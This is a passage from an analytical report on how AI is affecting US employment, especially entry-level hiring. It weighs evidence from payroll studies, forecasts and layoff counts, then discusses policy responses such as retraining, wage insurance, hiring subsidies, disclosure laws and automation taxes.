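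Junior staff also tend to get tasks that someone else can check, such as summarising documents or fixing small software bugs. Senior staff already review this work, so firms can give it to AI without creating a new way to catch mistakes.

Trainees' routine work helped to pay for their training. A firm might have a trainee who costs $60,000 a year, does routine work worth $50,000, and is worth another $20,000 as a future senior employee. The firm gains $10,000 by hiring the trainee. If AI can do the routine work for $5,000, the trainee is worth only $25,000 to the firm, and it stops hiring. It may still need experienced staff in ten years, but each firm can hope to hire people whom other firms have trained.

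AI could also help beginners by letting them take on harder work sooner. In the example, the firm would hire again if AI enabled the trainee to do more than $35,000 of extra work a year. Which effect is larger probably varies between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find weaker employment among young workers mainly where people use AI for automation. This is consistent with their explanation, but they do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

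Workers' assessments also fit the argument. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and found that those with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year, while only 10 per cent considered their own job loss likely. The sample was far from typical, with about 30 per cent in computing and mathematical jobs. People also often think a risk is greater for others than for themselves.

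### Recent forecasts and what they assume

The most alarming prominent forecast came from Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, or 6.9 million people. Reaching 10 per cent would mean about 10 million more people out of work. The forecast runs to May 2030, so it could still come true, but only if AI replaces workers much faster than they can find other jobs.

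Goldman Sachs expects up to 9 per cent of workers to lose their jobs during the transition to AI, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In August 2025 the bank had estimated 6 to 7 per cent, within a range of 3 to 14 per cent. Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent, so the increase must come from other parts of the calculation.

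The effect of such job losses on unemployment depends on how quickly they occur and how long workers take to find new jobs. In June, Goldman estimated that the 9 per cent amounted to about 15 million workers over a decade. If 1.5 million lost their jobs each year and took six months to find new ones, about 750,000 would be unemployed at any time, adding 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If a recession concentrated half of the losses in two years and each search took a year, the rate would rise by about 2.2 points.

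The consultancy McKinsey estimates that 6 million to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035. In *How workers will adapt in the AI era*, McKinsey also estimates that existing technology could in theory automate tasks that fill more than half of US work hours, but it doesn't expect the technology to replace the people who do them. People sometimes confuse this much larger estimate of what is technically possible with forecasts of how many workers may need to change occupation.

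Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected the share of Americans in the labour force to stay close to its historical trend until 2030, even though they also expected AI to improve greatly. They gave a 14 per cent chance to extremely rapid progress, which the accompanying paper of the same name describes as AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The paper finds that experts expect much larger economic effects if this happens. The survey closed in February 2026, so the forecasts do not account for later models.

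### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne classified 47 per cent of American employment as at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what computers might become able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs, a distinction many readers missed. A decade later, unemployment was below 4 per cent. An earlier study judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but according to Anthropic, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth ten years later. The government's occupational projections have usually got the direction right, but have predicted little more than extending past trends would.

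Employers have overestimated the short-term effects of AI too. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14 per cent reported reductions a year later. In 2026, 39 per cent expected reductions over the following year. That forecast may also be too high, or companies may have needed more time than they expected to reorganise their work around AI.

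Goldman offers another reason job losses might come late. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell mostly during recessions and did not recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. A low layoff rate in a growing economy is therefore limited evidence against future displacement. Forecasters could keep using this argument to excuse missed predictions, but they can test it in the next recession. If Goldman is right, employment should fall further in the occupations where companies have automated the most work than in others equally sensitive to a downturn, and it should stay lower after the economy recovers.

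## Reading employment data for signs of displacement

Any study of displacement has to estimate what employment would have been without AI, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they do it. Suppose a company employed 100 customer-service staff in 2022 and employs 80 now. If falling sales would have cut the number to 85 anyway, AI accounts for five of the 20 lost jobs. If the number would otherwise have grown to 110, AI accounts for 30 jobs, including 10 that were never created.

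### Estimating employment without AI

Many studies compare employment in occupations that score high and low for exposure to AI. If employment falls by 5 per cent in the exposed occupations and rises by 4 per cent in the others, the difference is 9 percentage points. That difference measures AI's effect only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. This is a strong assumption because the exposed group consists largely of office jobs, while the other includes construction and cleaning.

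Other researchers compare employment at firms that adopt AI with employment at firms that don't. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt it because they have more money to spend on new software. Adopters can also take customers from their rivals. If an adopter grows from 100 to 110 employees while its rival shrinks from 100 to 80, the adopter's employment growth is 30 percentage points higher, even though the two firms together have lost ten jobs.

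The simplest method extends an earlier employment trend and compares it with actual employment. It needs no comparison group, but any shortfall includes the effect of everything else that changed.

Much else changed around the time ChatGPT was released. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release, and expensive borrowing discourages companies from expanding. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and began to cut back. Remote work made it easier to send jobs abroad and may have made beginners harder to train. Disrupted schooling may have left some graduates less prepared. A change to American tax law also stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

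These explanations imply different patterns in the data. Damage from interest rates should ease after rates peak, and a correction of pandemic over-hiring should end once employment is back to normal. Outsourcing should mostly affect jobs that people can do remotely. Poor schooling should hurt young graduates even in professions where AI does little.

### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the Stanford economists who suggested that AI replaces beginners' textbook knowledge first, have unusually detailed data for testing such predictions. Their records come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues,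 and tracked employment in each group by age. Their August 2026 revision reports six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
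3. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.
4. It comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed.
5. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising.
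6. Base pay has diverged much less than employment, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The study's headline figure comes from the second fact:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs.

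Some of that growth may consist of people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten graduates then become care workers instead of bookkeepers. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, and the same calculation gives a shortfall of 18 per cent, although everyone has a job. Moves between occupations don't fully explain the real data, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 per cent while employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11 per cent. But the loss of jobs among the young is much smaller than 19 per cent.

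Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and then 16 per cent, but these came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, so they are not directly comparable with the current figure. On the simpler measure used now, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next 11 months. Comparing the current figure with the original 13 per cent would wrongly suggest that it widened by six.

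### How the result stands up to rival explanations

To test for other causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers' employment growth in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, then adjusted for other features of those occupations. The table gives their estimates for firms with records going back to 2018, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjustment | Growth in most exposed group relative to least exposed (percentage points) | 95 per cent range |
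|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mainly in industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of rates on office work.

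The pattern also remains after excluding computer occupations or technology firms, so over-hiring in technology and the tax change are unlikely to explain all of it. It appears in jobs that people can't do from home, so outsourcing isn't the whole explanation either. Results are similar with five other measures of exposure, and after including part-time workers or firms that entered or left the data. However, Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

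The researchers name three weaknesses themselves.

Adjusting for **education** roughly halves the estimate, and the range then includes zero. If pandemic disruption made recent graduates less employable, the adjustment correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI is best at what universities teach, needing a degree is part of what makes a job exposed, and the adjustment removes some of the effect the study is trying to measure. These two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed group.

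Young workers' employment in the occupations most and least exposed to AI did not move in parallel before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, their employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 came after the groups had returned to their pre-pandemic positions in late 2022. A simple correction for over-hiring should have stopped at that point. The further fall is a good argument against over-hiring as the sole cause, though some other long-running change could still be responsible.

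National surveys show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a range from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the most exposed jobs grew 24.5 points more than in the least exposed in the survey, but 7.4 points less in the ADP data. Changes to the survey's population weights explain some of the disagreement. ADP's sample also has few very small firms, and the main analysis leaves out new ones, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers it doesn't cover.

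Estimates that compare occupations within the same firm point in the same direction, but they became more sensitive to technical choices after Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) improved their data processing. In their summary of the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they accept that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. They have strong evidence that the job market for young office workers has weakened in large American firms, weaker evidence about the cause, and still weaker evidence about the size of the effect in the whole economy.

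### Why other careful studies find no clear signal

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the share of workers in each occupation across the whole labour market and how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed (Fortune, 2026). If AI were replacing people on a large scale, those shares should change unusually fast and people from exposed jobs should take longer to find work. The lab's first report found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to a Brookings article by the same team. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

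Both the Yale and Stanford findings can be right. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so these young, exposed workers were fewer than 5.7 of every 100 in the sample. If their employment had grown by 10 per cent instead of falling by 11, the sample would have at most 1.2 more workers for every 100 it started with. A change that small, spread over three and a half years and hundreds of occupations, is easy to miss in national totals. The first fact listed in the Stanford study is that there is no economy-wide displacement.

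Low adoption is another reason to expect small national effects. Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so even a large effect on those workplaces would look much smaller in an average of all employers.

#### Unemployment among graduates

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied a group that many people expect AI to hurt. They used data for June to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the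 rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

However, unemployment figures don't count a graduate who wanted to be an accountant but works in a shop. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

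The fall in employment is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu's result, but averaging may explain the difference. If a fifth of graduates had such degrees and the others were unaffected, a 5-point fall among that fifth would lower employment among all graduates by only one point. A change that small may not show up in the Current Population Survey, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found very noisy for small groups of young workers.

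#### Denmark

Denmark's administrative registers let researchers follow individual workers and firms. According to Digital Applied (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard studied the adoption of AI tools in 2023 and 2024 among 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms and found no significant effect on wages or hours. According to the same article, economists at Anthropic found no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed American workers.

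The Danish result is good evidence that chatbots did not quickly change pay or working hours for people who used them. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because agents came into wide use after the study period. Wages and hours are also measured only for people in work, while the Stanford study found the change among people whom firms did not hire. Danish employers may also have responded differently from American ones.

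### What adopting firms show

The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, reports that headcount at firms adopting AI has grown relative to non-adopters since October 2022. Over the same period, demand for the roles most exposed to AI has fallen relative to the least exposed. Firms could be using AI to expand while hiring fewer people for the work it does best, or they could have adopted AI because they were expanding.

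Total headcount may hide a change in who gets hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of résumés and job adverts by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found fewer people entering junior roles. They also cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates. This fits less well with their own finding that the change comes from hiring.

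ADP removes firms' identities from its data, so the Stanford researchers could not tell which firms had adopted AI. Instead, they compared states by their rates of Claude use. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest. Displacement would produce this pattern, but states with heavy use may also have more of the technology and finance firms that were cutting back for other reasons.

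Even with perfect records of AI adoption, comparing adopters with non-adopters could understate AI's effect on employment. A firm may stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI next year, and so count as a non-adopter with falling employment. A firm that bought licences nobody uses may count as an adopter.

### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

The trend method produced one of the largest estimates of 2026 in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, published in November with the policy group RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report its finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. The researchers say the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They also caution that interest rates and the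 end of pandemic hiring may explain some of it.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from roughly 32.6 million. The rest of the 1.5 million shortfall, about 800,000, consists of jobs that the trend line predicted but that were never created.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the growth rate assumed in the trend line. Over the seven years since 2019, lowering the assumed annual growth rate by 0.2 percentage points would remove more than 450,000 of the missing jobs, and lowering it by about 0.7 points would remove them all. Slower growth is plausible because the baby boomers are retiring. The period used to draw the line also matters, since it includes a deep recession and ends after a decade of recovery.

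Counting the 700,000 from April 2023 may also exaggerate AI's role. If the trend line rises by 1 per cent a year, it stood at about 32.3 million that month, so employment was some 300,000 above trend. Some of the later fall would then be a return to trend. The fall also began only five months after ChatGPT's launch, before many companies could have reorganised their work around it.

Still, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell. A general slowdown can't easily explain that difference, although a correction after heavy office hiring could. A useful check would be to fit the trend line to data from 2005 to 2015 and see how well it predicts employment in 2019. If it misses by a million jobs with no generative AI involved, a gap of 1.5 million in 2026 is weak evidence of displacement.

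The report's evidence on beginners is more specific but modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. An average share of 20 per cent, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent. Adverts are becoming a less reliable guide to hiring, because AI makes it easy for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

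### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. That averages about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg reported in November that American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, so layoffs attributed to AI are around 0.3 per cent of a normal month's total.

The monthly figures are also erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265, a fall of 97 per cent. The count can swing this much without any change in AI's ability to replace people, because a few large announcements can dominate a month and executives' explanations follow fashion. In the first nine months of the year, employers cited AI for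 120,136 cuts, more than they blamed on anything else (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Market and economic conditions have since overtaken AI as the most cited reason.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, a practice critics call "AI washing". Telling investors that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds better than admitting to weak sales or careless hiring. Some companies also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, has pointed out that the money for a role can go to AI even if AI does not replace the worker. AI spending causes these job losses, but they count as displacement only if AI takes over the work.

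The count also leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, because it includes only announced layoffs for which the company names AI as the reason. If the Stanford study is right that the change comes through hiring, layoff counts would miss most of it even if every company reported its reasons honestly. A company that fears bad publicity may also prefer to call its cuts a "restructuring". Some errors make the count too high and others make it too low, and nobody knows which are larger, so 208,000 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of people AI has displaced.

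### Goldman's reading at the end of 2026

Goldman's economists see more evidence of displacement than Yale's researchers do. Goldman economist Sarah Dong wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The bank finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also finds that, outside manufacturing, industries that use AI more have had slower job growth and higher unemployment, a relationship it describes as statistically significant.

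Statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Computing and publishing have some of the highest rates of AI use, at over 60 per cent of firms, but the technology industry also over-hired in the pandemic, so job losses there could be due to either. Comparing workers of different ages within the same occupation separates these causes better than comparing industries does.

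In June, Goldman estimated AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries it affects. Even if that rate had applied for three and a half years, the total would be roughly 460,000 jobs, less than a third of the Burning Glass figure. That total is also small compared with the 5.4 million people employers hire each month. Goldman describes 2026 as a year of low hiring and low firing. Lichtenberg reports that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was at its lowest level on record in early November.

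Low firing fits the Stanford finding on separations, but it doesn't point specifically to AI. When few people leave their jobs, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, which hurts first-time job seekers most. This could affect young office workers more than others even without AI, because many enter the labour market only after university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which suggests that late entry is not the main cause.

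Goldman also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the general trend in construction. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoffs are a count of announcements, while the construction figure is a departure from a trend and has the same uncertainty as the Burning Glass estimate. The construction jobs are also temporary, and few people laid off from work such as graphic design will take them.

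#### People who lost exposed jobs

A Goldman study published in October used a government survey of people who had lost their jobs involuntarily. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, according to Lichtenberg. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The study grouped people by how exposed their old jobs were, so the exposed group includes some who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an employer running out of money. But the group's slow return to work is another sign of weak hiring in exposed occupations.

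In that study, workers under 35 found full-time work sooner than older ones. This seems to contradict the Stanford finding that the young suffer most, but the two studies cover different people. Goldman's survey includes only people who had a job to lose, while the Stanford gap comes mainly from people whom firms never hired. A 24-year-old programmer who is laid off may find work again quickly, while a classmate who never got a first programming job is reflected only in the Stanford data.

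### Pay, labour's share and enrolment

Displacement might reduce pay before it reduces employment, but the evidence conflicts. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in occupations with high AI use after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford study finds almost the reverse, with lower employment but little change in pay.

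The two studies measure pay differently. Payroll records can follow the same person, while an occupation's average also changes when people enter or leave it. The effect in the Apollo study is largest among service workers, at 24.3 per cent, and absent among top earners, which is odd if AI is the cause. Wages at the bottom rose unusually fast during the staff shortage after the pandemic, so the end of that shortage may explain part of the later slowdown.

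Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to employees as pay and benefits, is an even poorer guide. Suppose national income is $100 and employees receive $50. If profits from selling chips and computing then rise by $3 and pay rises by $1, labour's share falls from 50 to 49 per cent, even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. A falling share could reflect displacement, but also higher prices, an investment boom or weaker bargaining power.

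Enrolment in computer science has fallen since 2022, according to Revelio Labs, and Goldman finds that students increasingly choose subjects that lead to jobs less exposed to AI. These choices show what students expect, and their expectations may come from headlines about layoffs. If fewer students train as programmers, employment of young programmers will fall a few years later even if companies want to hire as many as before. Researchers comparing exposed and unexposed occupations could then mistake the shortage of applicants for displacement.

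## Choosing policies for workers who lose jobs or cannot enter them

American unemployment insurance generally pays only people with a recent earnings record, and employers send layoff notices only when they dismiss workers, so neither helps a graduate who cannot find a first job. If AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has increased layoffs, as the payroll evidence suggests, both measures miss most of the harm. Laid-off workers, beginners, people on lower pay and governments that lose tax revenue need different remedies.

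### Helping people who have lost a job

Unemployment insurance supports people while they look for work, which helps most when similar jobs exist. Most American states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October to double that limit to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumps. Extra weeks are less useful to someone whose occupation is shrinking. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other responses.

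**Retraining** is the obvious policy, and the United States tried it for decades through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and longer unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to imports. Hyman (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict government investigators. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. A 2012 evaluation by the research company Mathematica matched participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants earned less over four years, partly because they spent so long in training.

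Training designed around one industry's vacancies has a better record. These programmes screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want and help trainees find jobs. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. But the trials enrolled low-wage workers, and a designer who used to earn $80,000 may gain nothing from a course that leads to a $45,000 job. One of the most successful programmes also taught IT support, much of which AI can now do.

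**Wage insurance** is for people who can find work only at lower pay. Under the trade programme, workers over 50 could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000. Someone whose wages fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared people just above and below the age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by around 10 percentage points in the first two years, and the researchers concluded that the scheme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefit payments.

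That is an unusually good result, though it comes from workers near 50 who lost their jobs to trade. Wage insurance works by getting people to accept a lower-paid job sooner, so it would help less if AI also reduced the number of those jobs. It does nothing for beginners, who have no previous wage to insure, or for people whose pay stagnates in their current jobs.

### Getting beginners hired

Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9 per cent less and took roughly ten years to catch up. The job market they entered later recovered, but an occupation that AI has permanently changed may not.

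The simplest remedy is to pay employers to hire beginners. Suppose the government offers $5,000 a head, employers claim it for 100 people, and they would have hired 70 of them anyway. The government spends $500,000 to add 30 jobs, or about $16,700 each:

cost per added job = subsidy / share of hires that the subsidy caused

| Hires that would have happened anyway | Cost per added job |
|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 |
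| 70% | $16,700 |
| 90% | $50,000 |

Even these figures are too low if subsidised beginners take jobs from other people. If a third of the 30 added jobs would otherwise have gone to slightly older applicants, the cost in the middle row rises to $25,000.

Sweden tried this policy on a large scale when it cut employers' payroll tax for young workers from 2007. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019) found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. But employers also got the tax cut for young people they already employed. Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz estimated that each added job cost more than four times as much as hiring someone directly at the average wage.

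AI could make the waste worse. In the earlier example of a trainee who cost $60,000 but was worth only $25,000 once AI could do the routine work, a $5,000 subsidy would be far too small to change the firm's decision, so the money would go mostly to firms that still wanted trainees. A government could reduce the waste by paying only when a firm employs more beginners than in previous years, although growing firms would still collect money for hires they had already planned.

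Apprenticeships tie the money to training. Another Mathematica evaluation from 2012, covering ten American states, found that apprentices earned about $6,600 more in the sixth year after enrolling than similar people who had done less of an apprenticeship or none. The study was not randomised, so some of the gain may reflect who stayed rather than the training itself. Many American apprentices also work in construction, where AI does little. Employers there can recover some of the cost of training from the apprentice's routine work. In an office, AI could do that work instead, leaving employers with less income to offset the cost.

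*The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) models firms that hire too few juniors, both because rivals can poach them and because managers care too much about short-term results. Zhang concludes that the standard corrections aimed at firms fail when managers are short-sighted, and proposes that universities design short residencies that are immediately useful to firms. The idea is plausible, but it rests on a theoretical model, and nobody has shown that a few months' residency can replace years of supervised work.

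Governments can also employ beginners themselves. The essay *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) argues for doing this through national service. Direct employment avoids paying firms for hires they would have made anyway, but a year in a school or a care home gives an aspiring accountant little accounting experience.

### Making employers report what AI does to jobs

Since 2025 New York has asked employers filing notices of large layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the following year. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 announced cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. If even 5 per cent of those were in New York, that would be about 7,000 jobs. Not every cut requires a notice, but the absence of any notice citing AI suggests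 that employers give investors and regulators different explanations. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the rules don't make clear what counts as AI involvement or whether employers must answer.

California's new law is more specific. From July 2027, an employer whose mass layoff is wholly or substantially due to automation must list the job functions it is automating. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier versions would also have required a notice when AI led a firm to stop hiring, but legislators removed that part. The final law only orders a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028. It therefore covers the same kind of layoffs that New York's form failed to find, and its only provision for people seeking a first job is the report. Connecticut began requiring similar information in layoff notices in October.

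Cost doesn't seem to be a strong reason for leaving hiring out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) estimated that running a broader version would cost the state a one-time $1.8 million plus at least $400,000 a year, though employers would also have had costs.

The main federal proposal is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Josh Hawley. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacated posts they had decided not to fill. Unfilled posts would count only if someone had held them in the previous quarter. A firm with 100 employees that had planned to hire ten more, but bought AI instead, would not report those ten jobs.

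The U.S. Senate referred the bill to committee in November 2025, and members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. That same month, New York's legislature passed a bill requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effect on hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

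All these rules depend on employers to say what caused a decision, which even honest employers may be unable to do. A firm that buys AI and loses a big client in the same quarter can blame either for 20 job cuts. Regular figures on hiring by age, occupation and use of AI would be more useful, because researchers could estimate the cause themselves. The Senate bill would let the Labor Department collect its information through existing surveys, which would be a natural place to gather these figures too.

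### Taxing automation and sharing the proceeds

Displacement can also reduce tax revenue. Suppose a worker and employer together pay $14,000 a year in income and payroll taxes, and replacing the worker with AI saves the employer $40,000. If the employer pays 21 per cent corporate tax on that saving, the government collects $8,400 and is $5,600 worse off, before paying any benefits. But if the worker soon finds a similar job, the government collects both the $14,000 and the $8,400.

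Governments could tax automation directly, for example by taxing computing. Such a tax would fall on a laboratory looking for new drugs as well as on a company replacing its call centre staff, and firms could move some of their computing abroad. Reducing the tax advantage that machines already have looks more promising. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the American system taxed labour at 25 to 34 per cent, but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017. A government could narrow that gap by lowering payroll taxes or by making firms deduct the cost of software more slowly, without having to decide which software replaces people.

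Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would instead tax large technology companies and put the money into an "AI Horizon Fund" for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. A tax on the industry's profits would discourage particular uses of AI less than a charge on computing would, but revenue would fall if the AI boom ended, possibly just as more people needed help. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public a direct ownership stake in major AI companies, according to Semafor. The public would then share in the companies' losses as well as their gains.

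None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Sperling's case for full employment over cash

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, objects to plans that would give every American an equal payment or an equal stake in AI. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) agrees that governments should share very large gains widely, but argues that such plans undervalue the purpose and social contact people get from work, and don't account for how a tight job market helps workers win higher pay. He also expects the cost to crowd out job creation, and wants to spend the money on new jobs in care, education and public services instead.

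A rough calculation supports the crowding-out argument. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $270 billion, though no one could live on the payment. At $60,000 a job, including overheads, the same money would employ 4.5 million people, or about two thirds of everyone unemployed in November 2026.

Sperling's evidence that public jobs help people in the long run is weaker. He cites data showing that participants in the Civilian Conservation Corps, a 1930s jobs programme, lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. But he puts unemployment in 1933 at 24.9 per cent. With unemployment at 4 per cent, a large public programme would draw many of its workers from private employers, including care homes that already struggle to recruit. It would also have to find suitable work for laid-off programmers, translators and others like them.

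Cash doesn't necessarily stop people working, either. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that Alaska's yearly payment to residents from its oil fund had no effect on overall employment, although part-time work increased. Larger payments may have more effect, but the drop in work can still be small. When Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, the share in work fell by about 2 percentage points. Sperling's argument is strongest while there are useful jobs to fill. If AI eventually did most work better and more cheaply than people, public jobs could become an expensive way of handing out cash, although some people might still prefer the jobs.

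### Acting before the evidence is in

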